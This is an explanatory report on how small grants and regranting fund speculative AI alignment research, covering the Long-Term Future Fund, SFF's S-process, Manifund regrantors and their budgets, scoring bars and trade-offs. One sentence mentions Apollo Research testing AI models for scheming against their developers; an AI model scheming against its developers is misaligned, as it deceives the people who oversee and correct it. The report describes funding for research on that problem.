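# Small Grants and Regranting for Speculative AI Alignment Research

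## What these grants are for and who makes them

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement by the UK's AI Security Institute. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on more capable ones, which is one reason researchers keep proposing new approaches. A handful of large funders supply most of the philanthropic money for this work. A smaller group makes small grants, often below $150,000, for ideas that the large funders and the AI companies have not taken up.

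Speculative alignment work is research on making AI systems do what people intend, based on an idea that no major laboratory or large funder was backing when the grant was made. How strange or ordinary the idea sounds does not matter. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, hoping to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. The approach is unusual, but UK AISI already funds it from a £27m program, so a small grant for the same idea today would not count as speculative.

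Two projects from 2025 probably do. Both raised money on Manifund, a website where donors fund public project proposals, and both appear in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. "Acausal research and interventions" concerns agents that cannot communicate but still take account of each other, each reasoning about what the other would choose. The researchers want to keep AI systems from mishandling such situations. Three people with grant budgets from Manifund gave them $80,000, which was everything the project raised on the site. "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" got $40,000 from one of the three; its aim, to judge by the title, is a model of the world that exists apart from any agent acting on it. (Nobody outside the laboratories can rule out that a team inside one was working on something similar. The public record shows only who paid.)

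An idea can also stop being speculative. The research group Timaeus started in 2023 on $143,000 from four people with Manifund budgets. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder.

### Why a large funder may pass

Reading a proposal, checking references and arranging payment take almost as long for a small grant as for a large one. If this work cost $5,000, a figure invented for illustration, it would add 20% to a grant of $25,000 but only 0.25% to a grant of $2m. Reviewing applications that are then rejected adds to the cost. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, covers a trial round called grantmaking.ai, which gave $1m to 33 projects out of 581 applications. That is nearly eighteen applications for each grant, and the grants averaged about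 $30,000. Coefficient Giving's grants averaged about $1.8m in 2025, and its staff would have to make about seventy grants of $25,000 to give away as much money as one grant of that size.

EA Funds, which runs several small-grant funds, says it is rarely practical for institutional funders, at their scale, to evaluate smaller grants or reply within weeks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, wrote in *Grantmaking* that it considered only researchers nominated by experts because it had limited evaluation capacity.

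A first-time applicant also has no track record to inspect. UK AISI's reviewers scored more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and a newcomer has little evidence of team capability. The reviewer must judge the idea itself, which may require a specialist in a subfield with very few members. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 through Manifund in 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). He now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI.

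Coefficient Giving explains in *Apply for Funding* that it finds most grants through its own research and keeps a limited set of open calls. One of these, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers activities such as training and events, and is not primarily for direct research. A newer call seeks founders of organizations and starts at $200,000. A theorist working alone who wants $40,000 therefore has few obvious places to apply. Laboratories also have to choose how to use their staff and computing time, both of which are needed for current products.

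Funders who pass on a proposal may be right to do so. If several competent funders have declined it, the next has some reason to think it weak, a problem economists call adverse selection. Anyone who funds proposals that others have passed over has to judge each time whether the lack of funding is evidence of weakness. Neel Nanda, who holds a Manifund budget, raised this problem when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship. He thought the project had fallen into a gap between existing funders, so its lack of money was not evidence against it.

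### Five ways of making the grant

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took applications from anyone at any time. Its managers spent less than half their working hours on the fund and the rest on the kind of work it funded, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35m. EA Funds now runs the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

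The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It uses a procedure called the S-process. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a "Recommender", draws a marginal value function for a project, which is a curve showing how much the next dollar would be worth at each amount already given. Software then calculates the grants from these curves and how much the funder trusts each Recommender. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, uses a redesigned version of the S-process.

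Manifund's regrantors are individuals, many of them AI safety researchers, who each receive a budget from donors and decide for themselves how to spend it. Twenty-two of them have made 331 grants totaling $5.1m.

Fast grants put a quick answer ahead of a thorough review. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, decides on requests for up to $20,000 in five days on average. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, can approve Speculation Grants outside the S-process timetable. As an incentive, each grantor's budget rises or falls with the value that the S-process later puts on their grants, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

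With an impact certificate, an investor pays for a project at the start and gets a tradable claim on whatever a retroactive funder may later pay for the results. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists impact markets and retroactive funding among the site's experiments. Retroactive prizes also pay for results after the work is done, but they involve no tradable claim. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had announced $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026.

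The table compares the five. The medians were calculated from the lists on Manifund's regranting page and in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The status column is based on the bulletin's November 1, 2026 edition.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Typical grant | Response time | Public record | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers who work in the field | About $43,000 on average; its successor states $10,000–$150,000 | Successor states 6–8 weeks and warns of delays | Grants database (incomplete); narrative payout reports up to March 2024 | Closed; successor takes applications |
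| S-process | Recommenders, then the funder | Median about $240,000 in 2025 | Just over five months from deadline to announcement in 2026 | Most recommendations, with sums by track | Active; 2026 main round announced |
| Manifund regrantors | One regrantor alone | Median about $6,000 in the 2025 cycle | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | Proposals, sums, names, often a comment | Active; raising money for the next program |
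| Fast and speculation grants | One grantor (SFF); BlueDot | Median $40,000 (SFF, 2025); up to $20,000 (BlueDot Rapid Grants) | Ahead of the next round (SFF); five days on average (BlueDot) | Sums, beside later recommendations (SFF); totals and a partial list (BlueDot) | Active |
| Impact certificates | Investors first, a retroactive funder later | No standard size | None: the final payment waits for results | Depends on the market; Manifund's projects are public | Experimental; retroactive prizes continue |

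SFF is a slightly awkward fit among these funders. Only 29 of its 88 recommendations in 2025 were for less than $150,000, and the largest, to the AI Futures Project, was just over $2m. But the same round recommended support for research led by single named individuals, and most recipients had already received a Speculation Grant.

### How small the small grants are

Manifund's compilers say the numbers in their bulletin are often best guesses based on public information. The last column gives the basis for each 2026 estimate.

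| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own plan, covering all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Compilers' estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
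| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Compilers' estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
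| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the LTFF closed |

The columns add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, but both totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice. For example, most of the $4m in the last row went into the first Lightcone Commons round. Coefficient Giving's public database also omits some of its grants, including the $160m to Resolution.

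Manifund and the LTFF together gave about 1.3% of the 2025 dollar total, and Manifund, BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund gave about the same share in 2026. SFF gave another 6% in 2025 and between 3% and 4% in 2026. The smaller funders account for a larger share of the number of grants. Manifund and the LTFF backed 164 projects in 2025, compared with 232 grants from Coefficient Giving, and BlueDot made more than 1,200 grants in the first ten months of 2026.

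The part that goes to speculative alignment work is smaller still. Forethought, which studies strategy for a world with superintelligent AI, received the most from Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle, at $365,000. A feature film received $100,000.

### Hits, counterfactuals and the funding bar

Funders of this kind usually defend their approach as hits-based giving. They accept that most grants will achieve little because they expect a few large successes to make up for the rest. A grant of size *g*, with probability *p* of a success worth *V*, is worth making if *pV* is greater than *g*. For a $25,000 grant with one chance in fifty, the success must be worth more than $1.25m. Nobody can observe *p* or *V* beforehand, and even after forty failures it is hard to tell whether a fund has good judgment. Manifund argues that its Timaeus grant alone justifies the $5.2m it has spent on regranting,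 but it values that grant by the money Timaeus later raised, which does not measure how much the research has helped alignment.

A grant's counterfactual is what would have happened without it, including whether another funder would have paid. Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 in 2023 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers. Apollo grew to around forty people, but Manifund calls this grant less exciting than some others because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2m.

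A fund's funding bar is the lowest rating at which it will still make a grant. The bar moves with the budget and the competition, so a rejection near it reflects the fund's budget more than the quality of the idea. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 proposals but the money covered 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing.

### Speed, decentralization and size

Quick funding decisions matter most to people without savings or an employer. EA Funds points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, and that some projects will not happen at all. If so, slow funders lose ideas before anyone has judged them, and they lose more from outsiders than from established groups that can wait five months. However, funders who decide quickly do less checking.

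Decentralization here means how many people can each approve a grant alone. Manifund argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by contacts, location and expertise, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. If one evaluator in ten would fund an idea, a single grantmaker has a 10% chance of backing it, while the chance that at least one of thirteen regrantors backs it is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%, if they judge independently. The chance is the same for a bad idea with equal appeal, which is the main objection to letting people decide alone. Real regrantors also aren't independent, as five of them funded Forethought.

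A grant's size limits what it can test. Bloom's $25,000 grant funded six months of one person's research, but it would not have covered a team or much computing power. Small grants should therefore favor theory, small experiments and first attempts over ideas that prove useful only at scale. According to EA Funds, funding at this level is often all-or-nothing, since a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs.

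A grant's size, its speed and the number of people who decide on it tend to vary together. A Manifund regrant is usually small, quick and decided by one person, while an S-process recommendation is larger, slower and based on many people's judgments. If one mechanism funds stranger ideas than another, that difference alone is not enough to tell which feature was responsible.

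## Running an open application fund: the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published a list of invented applications, blended from real ones, to show donors what their money would fund. One applicant had a doctorate in machine learning and wanted $120,000 for a year's work on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. A real applicant like this could apply at any time, without anyone introducing them to the fund.

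### From form to payment

Until 2021 the fund ran three rounds a year, with about fifty applications in each. Asya Bergal, who became chair that February, switched to rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) she guessed that the switch had been a pretty big boost to the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that funders with fixed rounds or narrower programs never saw. EA Funds invited requests for $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. Applicants could ask the fund to keep their grant out of its public reports, and could let it share their proposal with other funders.

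The chair assigned each application to one manager, the "principal investigator", who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then score it too. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded the funding bar. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, two of the managers, wrote in the fund's post containing the invented applications that the bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that.

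Suppose three managers gave the interpretability proposal 5, 3 and 0. The average, 2.67, would have cleared the bar in June 2023 and missed it in September, although one manager was as enthusiastic as the scale allowed. (A regrantor who felt that way could simply have paid.)

A zero meant, in principle, that the grant was equivalent to burning the money. A negative score meant that the project would do harm, even ignoring its cost. Managers differed in how they scored grants that seemed only slightly harmful. One told a reader that they still gave such grants a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave a negative score and offered to delete it if others felt strongly.

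Few proposals can have had three scores, though, because by 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal also reviewing them. When only one person scored a proposal, its average was that person's score. The ratings were also rough. Zhang and Parikh explained that managers tried to estimate how likely a grant was to belong above the bar, and took less care over the exact number when the answer was obvious. The difference between a 3.5 and a 4.5 is therefore a poor measure of how much better one grant was than the other.

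The managers often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could have earned in industry.

The fund managers' approval was only a recommendation to the charity that held the money. That charity was Effective Ventures until the middle of 2025, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) absorbed EA Funds. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) explained that CEA staff would check each recommendation for legal compliance, much as Effective Ventures had done. These checks seldom stopped a grant, judging by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund that several of the same people ran with the same −5 to +5 scale. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* reported that almost all approved applications passed. The applicant then signed the paperwork with a grant administrator and received the money.

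Delay was the more common problem at this stage. EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations from June 1 to July 31, 2025, while the two organizations merged. It could still pay for a grant that managers had recommended by June 1 if the applicant completed due diligence by June 10. Managers kept evaluating applications during the pause, but anyone who applied after May 9 could not expect the fund to process a grant before August. When work resumed, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* told applicants that registered charities in the US and UK would come first and that individuals should allow extra time.

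### How money moved the bar

Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. The invented grants in the table come from their post, and the fund would probably have refused each one on the next smaller budget.

| Budget for six months | Bar | Example of a grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended theorist to spend a year investigating new ways in which advanced models fail |
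| $1m | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for the year of interpretability research |
| $5m | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations |
| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist, whose earlier grant had brought no substantial results, to move into agent foundations |
| $10m | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think particularly impactful |

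Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it should reason, is among the most speculative kinds of alignment work. But the theorist in the first row also proposed open-ended, independent research. The two proposals differ most clearly in the evidence about the applicants, one of whom had strong recommendations and the other a disappointing earlier grant. This matters for a fund that tries to back strange ideas, because the people who have them often lack both references and results.

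The bar moved so much because the LTFF spread its money over months but not over years. Its managers did not claim to know when a dollar would do the most good, they had no good way to invest idle cash, and donors had complained in the past when EA Funds paid out slowly. The fund therefore lowered its bar and looked for more applications in a rich year, and in a poor year it rejected people it would have funded twelve months earlier. The managers calculated that 28% of their grants from earlier in 2022 would have failed the bar they adopted at the end of that year, assuming their ratings were consistent.

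The poor year followed the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. By July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1m in reserve and was spending about $1m a month. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met the fund's standard. Some of the applicants affected may not have known this. One person who had applied in April 2023 wrote publicly that they had sent two emails over four months and received no reply, and a manager apologized.

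Open Philanthropy, which had historically supplied about 40% of the fund's money, offered two dollars for every dollar that other donors gave, up to $3.5m. EA Funds reported in December 2023 that donors had given enough to secure the full match.

### Managers with other jobs

The LTFF's five managers in 2020 wrote in *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* that they were all volunteers. Later managers also had main jobs elsewhere. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy. According to the ARM Fund, the guest managers in 2023 included Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge who studied alignment failures, and Thomas Larsen, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which advocates regulation.

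Parikh described this as part of the fund's thesis. Someone who spends most of the week doing research or running an organization keeps learning what the work is like and can notice when a proposal is better than it sounds. Such people are also hard to hire full time, since most would rather do the work than fund it.

The arrangement suited a small fund. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1m. Those 263 are nearly a third of the roughly 820 grants in the fund's history.

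Managers each worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, by Bergal's account. There were nine managers in the summer of 2023, so together they had 27 to 90 hours a week for about 17 new applications. That is about 1.6 to 5.3 hours per application, including the reading, any call with the applicant and the write-up. (Parikh, then the only full-time employee of EA Funds, may have added more.) An expert can reject a weak proposal in that time, but usually needs longer to understand an unfamiliar theoretical program well enough to disagree with everyone else about it.

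The fund became slower to reply to applicants. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean over its whole history was 54 days. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap fits Bergal's account that a few applicants waited a very long time. She rewrote the application form to warn that the fund might miss a stated deadline and to suggest that applicants also apply elsewhere.

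Bergal traced the problem to the fund's structure. Part-time managers had no boss to hold them to their hours. With rolling applications, they faced a separate deadline for every applicant, whereas fixed rounds had let them plan around one busy period. Managers also left often, and each new one needed more of Bergal's time, which made her a bottleneck.

The fund's managers also argued less about grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that they had combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus. Four years later, Bergal thought the fund had become a "solitary grantmaking machine". She considered going back to rounds or turning the fund into a set of independent regrantors, and left both options to her successor.

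### Why it closed

According to an estimate in Manifund's bulletin, the fund was giving away about $1.2m a year by 2025, or roughly an eighth of its peak. The two-month pause explains some of that fall, but not most of it.

When Parikh announced the closure in August, CEA was already well into preparing a different kind of fund. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, wrote that April in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that he was hiring full-time leaders for the LTFF, who would write a new strategy and by default choose a new name. CEA's job advertisement, *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, offered the new head wide latitude to decide what the fund should become. Parikh's reasons for the closure explain why the existing managers did not stay to run the new fund.

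Writing for himself in *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh said that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several high-volume programs do now. He added that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, had just started.

Parikh also disagreed with the many people who expect very large donations from employees of AI companies and conclude that the field needs more hours of evaluation. Parikh thought the larger shortage was of people who notice an important consideration that others have underrated and then act on it decisively. Adding reviewers who apply the same assumptions would not fix that shortage.

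His remaining reason was the difficulty of making unusual grants through a charity like CEA. Most of the LTFF's grants caused no problems, but a meaningful share of those Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These grants were legally complex, and some put CEA's reputation at risk. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh limited which grants he would consider so that they fit the charity's operations.

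He called this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, though not one he wanted to make himself. It is still a drawback for anyone who funds speculative work through a charity. A fund's records show any grants that reviewers blocked, but not the proposals that a manager stopped considering. If managers had learned which grants to avoid, one would expect a high pass rate at the legal stage, like the one the ARM Fund reported.

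It is unclear how much of this friction comes simply from being a charity. EA Funds and CEA say they are working to reduce it, and Parikh pointed out that the successor may still make all of these kinds of grants.

### Dividing the balance

The LTFF had about $3.7m left. The managers set aside three-quarters, about $2.8m, for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, in which Parikh and Habryka would take part. They reasoned that they should keep choosing the grants because donors had trusted them in particular. Spreading the money this way also meant they didn't have to lower their standards to spend it all. The remaining quarter, about $0.9m, went to the fund that CEA was starting.

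Habryka was in an awkward position because he was both a manager of the fund that was paying and the founder of the platform receiving the money. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee, which would have come to at most $140,000. A reader of the announcement replied that fees were the smaller part of the problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving out the money. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

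### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on August 11, 2026, with a seed grant of about $1m. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full time, and at the launch he was hiring a full-time program officer. The fund is always open to applications. Grants above $300,000 should be rare, and Lundin does not expect to make any above about $1m.

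The new fund covers technical safety research, AI governance, and supporting work such as forecasting. It also accepts some projects on subjects like digital sentience. Unlike the LTFF, it will not fund work on biological or nuclear risks unless AI is involved. Parikh remains as an adviser.

Parikh argued against CEA keeping the old name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team had not yet earned that reputation, good or bad. For donors, this means the 820 grants are not evidence about Lundin's choices. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new fund.

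Lundin declined to promise a response time at the launch. The fund now states six to eight weeks, which is longer than the LTFF's median in 2022 and early 2023. A fairer comparison will be possible once the new team has settled in and published its first quarterly report, which it promised before the end of the year.

### Full-time or part-time evaluators

Watine and Parikh disagree about who should judge the ideas, but each sees merit in the other's approach. Watine credits part-time managers with expertise and close connections to their fields, and expects to keep relying on them. Parikh accepts that small grants benefit from staff who can focus on them, especially when handling many applications and working with the operations team.

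Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers gradually lose touch. They spend little time on technical work, so they rarely develop a deep understanding of any area unless they arrive with many years of experience. Without that understanding, he argues, they struggle to become confident in ideas that others overlook or look down on. They can also become slow to change their minds, because their daily work doesn't force them to notice when an assumption has proved wrong.

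This is a strong argument for speculative research. Evaluators who don't understand a proposal have to rely on what other people think of it, which almost by definition counts against neglected ideas. The LTFF team can also cite its support for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. The ARM Fund says the team was the first to pay for them, when other funders were skeptical of anything but papers and dense blog posts. But the fund chose that example itself, and it concerns communication rather than research.

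A former LTFF manager replied to Bergal's post with the opposite advice, which was to hire people with more time and less expertise. This person wrote that part-time managers had a fair amount of power with little training or support, and that they moved money mainly within their existing social circles with relatively little supervision. Those circles also matter for strange ideas, because a researcher who evaluates grants knows which colleagues do good work despite an odd agenda, but is much less likely to know whether a stranger with an equally odd agenda does. The open form let such strangers apply, but they still had to persuade an insider who had perhaps three hours to spare.

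Expertise is also narrow. Someone who studies how neural networks represent concepts may be no better than a well-read generalist at judging a proof about idealized agents, and nine specialists together cover only a few subfields. A generalist with enough time can consult the right specialist. When CEA advertised for a full-time head, it preferred candidates with broad knowledge, though it was open to specialists who could learn new areas.

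Watine's main evidence for full-time leadership is the Animal Welfare Fund, another part of EA Funds. In just over a year under a full-time head, it went from raising about $3m annually to raising $10m. That is a good reason to expect the Transformative AI Fund to raise more money and answer its email. It is much weaker evidence that full-time staff choose better grants, especially in research where success may take years to recognize. EA Funds also expects a full-time team to learn from seeing thousands of applications and following the results, but feedback on speculative work will come slowly.

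The LTFF's record does not settle the matter either. Its delays grew as applications multiplied, a major donor collapsed and managers left, so part-time work was one of several causes. Nobody has published a comparison of how well full-time and part-time evaluators pick research that later proves valuable.

Still, most of the LTFF's problems arose outside the judging of grants. Managers missed deadlines, left emails unanswered and struggled to fit unusual grants within a charity's rules. Full-time staff can take over all of that work. The case for using practicing researchers is strongest when someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar idea makes sense. A fund could pay a researcher for a few hours to assess a proposal in their subfield and leave the rest to its employees. When recruiting managers, Bergal doubted whether people doing good research should take on the extra work of managing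 a fund, and this arrangement would ease that concern.

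## Combining evaluators who disagree: the S-process

Experts who read the same unusual proposal often disagree. Under the LTFF's averaged scores, two managers who saw no merit in an idea could outvote a third who strongly wanted to fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead lets each Recommender direct a share of the money. Its software works out what each would fund, given what the others are funding. The S in S-process stands for "simulation", because the Recommenders and the funder can try out many ways of dividing the money before the funder chooses one.

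### How the software divides the money

Each Recommender draws marginal value functions for the projects under review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, described how this worked when he was a Recommender in the second half of 2021. For every project he set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between those two points. Unless he bent it, the curve was a straight line. If *v* is the value of the first dollar and *c* is the most the project could use, the value of the next dollar after the project has received *x* is

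*m*(*x*) = *v*(1 − *x*/*c*)

With *v* = 10 and *c* = $200,000, the first dollar is worth 10. The next dollar is worth 5 once the project has $100,000, and nothing once it has $200,000.

The software then cycles through the Recommenders, each turn giving $1,000 of one Recommender's money to the project with the highest next-dollar value on that person's curves. The *x* in the formula counts money from everyone, so a popular project's next-dollar value soon falls for all its backers, and their remaining money goes to other projects. In 2021 the list also included an imaginary organization called "hold", used to save money for future rounds.

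In the turn-taking, only the order of each Recommender's own preferences affects where the money goes, so one who values a project at 1,000 gets no more turns than one who values a different project at 10. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates for different projects should have differed by factors of ten or a hundred. Nobody entered numbers like that, so in practice the curves worked mostly as rankings.

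The funder decides how much money each Recommender directs by drawing another set of curves, which show how much the funder values the next dollar spent on each Recommender's judgment. In Mowshowitz's round, the Recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, not counting money they returned.

Everyone can revise their curves during the round. In 2021, the Recommenders held four meetings, each lasting hours. The software identified where they disagreed, and they voted on which disagreements to discuss. They kept changing their numbers until the last meeting. In 2025, Jaan Tallinn, the only funder that year, could also adjust the final amounts himself.

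### One odd project and three evaluators

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each direct $100,000. A wants to fund an odd project, X, up to $60,000, and then Z. B and C both want to fund Y up to $120,000, and then Z. After sixty turns each, A has put $60,000 into X, and B and C have put $120,000 into Y between them. Each evaluator then spends their remaining $40,000 on Z.

| Project | From A | From B | From C | Total |
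|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Y | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Z | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

Now suppose the same people score the projects from −5 to +5, as the LTFF's managers did, and fund anything that averages more than 2.5. A gives X a 5, while B and C give it 0. The average is 1.67, so X gets nothing, whereas in the S-process A's support alone would be enough to fund it. Doubling the fund's budget wouldn't help X unless the managers also lowered the bar below 1.67.

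The funder can still limit the grant by trusting A less. If A had only $30,000 to direct, X would get $30,000.

B and C might think X is dangerous rather than useless. If they each scored it at −5, the average would fall to −1.67, but the S-process would still give X the full $60,000 because evaluators could not express harm with the 2021 curves.

Taking turns also creates a temptation to hide one's preferences. Suppose that B's second choice is W, not Z. An honest B puts $60,000 into Y and $40,000 into W. If B claims to see no value in Y, C's whole $100,000 goes to Y and B can spend everything on W. Y ends up only $20,000 worse off, while W gains $60,000. (Z loses the $40,000 that C would have given it.)

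Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote after taking part in four SFF rounds that evaluators can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He believed that his colleagues in 2021 had resisted doing so. A funder who notices can give that evaluator less money or choose someone else next time. The process therefore depends on a small group of people who expect to work together again.

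### When only one evaluator is excited

A lone supporter may be the only person who understands the proposal. If A has worked on X's problem for years and B and C have not, A's 5 is better evidence than their zeros, but averaging gives all three scores equal weight. Speculative proposals often have only one evaluator who understands them.

However, the supporter may be wrong. Suppose twelve people estimate a project's value, each with an independent, normally distributed error. Their average will usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate will, on average, be about 1.6 standard deviations too high. A process that follows the keenest evaluator will therefore tend to fund projects that evaluator has overrated. Fixed budgets reduce the problem, since backing one project means giving up something else, but they don't remove it.

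A reader of Mowshowitz's 2021 post suggested accepting more mistakes because, if the world is currently on course to lose, people trying to save it should take bets with more varied outcomes. Most group decisions, the reader argued, do the opposite. This is a good reason to fund long shots that would only waste the grant if they failed, but not to fund projects that could do serious damage.

Mowshowitz worried about the second kind. He called the problem the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can act alone, so that the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. The 2021 rules originally offered weak protection against it. If any Recommender objected to a grant, the money would still go out, but SFF would leave the grant off its public list. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to object to one organization, and he saw that people would then read his silence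 about the others as approval. The Recommenders unanimously gave up the right to object, which kept the list complete. After that, they could only use persuasion or, in an extreme case, an ultimatum.

The AI Objectives Institute received money in that round even though Mowshowitz thought its work was harmful. He believed the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control to impose a political agenda. A co-founder replied that the group was trying hard not to have such an agenda and had probably explained itself badly. Another reader doubted that the grant was a great use of money but did not think it obviously harmful. An averaged vote might have stopped the grant, but that decision would have rested partly on an interpretation the institute disputed.

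Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. He also proposed paying first for projects that most Recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money, so that nobody would gain by waiting for someone else to pay.

SFF has since added some averaging. In 2025 its software included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the average of all the real participants' curves, weighted equally. It directed $3.58m, about a tenth of the round.

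### The 2025 round

Twelve people took part in 2025. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track about avoiding concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track about using AI to help disempowered people. Together with the Synthetic Mean, they recommended $34.33m. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29m of this in AI and $2.5m in biosecurity.

| Source of the recommendations | People | Estimate before the round | Amount recommended | Average per person |
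|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |
| Synthetic Mean | none | none | $3.58m | — |

The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed nearly eight times as much money per person as the Fairness Track's. Tallinn may have trusted them more, or they may have found more projects worth funding; the totals fit either explanation. They did not limit themselves to freedom projects, since applications that had asked to be considered only for the Freedom Track received just $1.11m from all twelve Recommenders and the Synthetic Mean.

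Of the 88 projects on the published list, 30 got all their money from the Recommenders of a single track. AI Safety Camp, which organizes research projects for newcomers to the field, got $200,000 from the Freedom Track alone, and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $85,000 from the Main Track alone. Each track had at least three members, so these projects may have had more than one supporter, but they didn't need broad agreement across the round to get funded.

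The Synthetic Mean gave nothing to 57 of the 88, but averaging would not necessarily have rejected all of these. The Synthetic Mean took turns like everyone else, so by the time it reached a popular project, other Recommenders might already have funded it. For example, MATS, which trains alignment researchers, received $289,000 from the Main Track. It received nothing from the Synthetic Mean, but that doesn't show that most people disliked it.

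The Synthetic Mean gave a combined 42% of its money to three institutions, FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. But it also gave $147,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program and $63,000 to research led by James Payor, so averaging still funded some small research efforts.

Nearly $10m of the round consisted of Matching Pledges, which pay out only if other donors contribute too. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted one, to reflect the outside money that a pledge might attract. The drawback for speculative work is that applicants whose ideas no other donor wants to fund may never receive the pledged money.

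### Growing totals and the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually gives away more than it predicts. The table uses the estimates and totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for the general rounds up to 2024, and adds the two most recent rounds.

| Round | Estimate | Total announced |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $1m–$2m | $2.0m |
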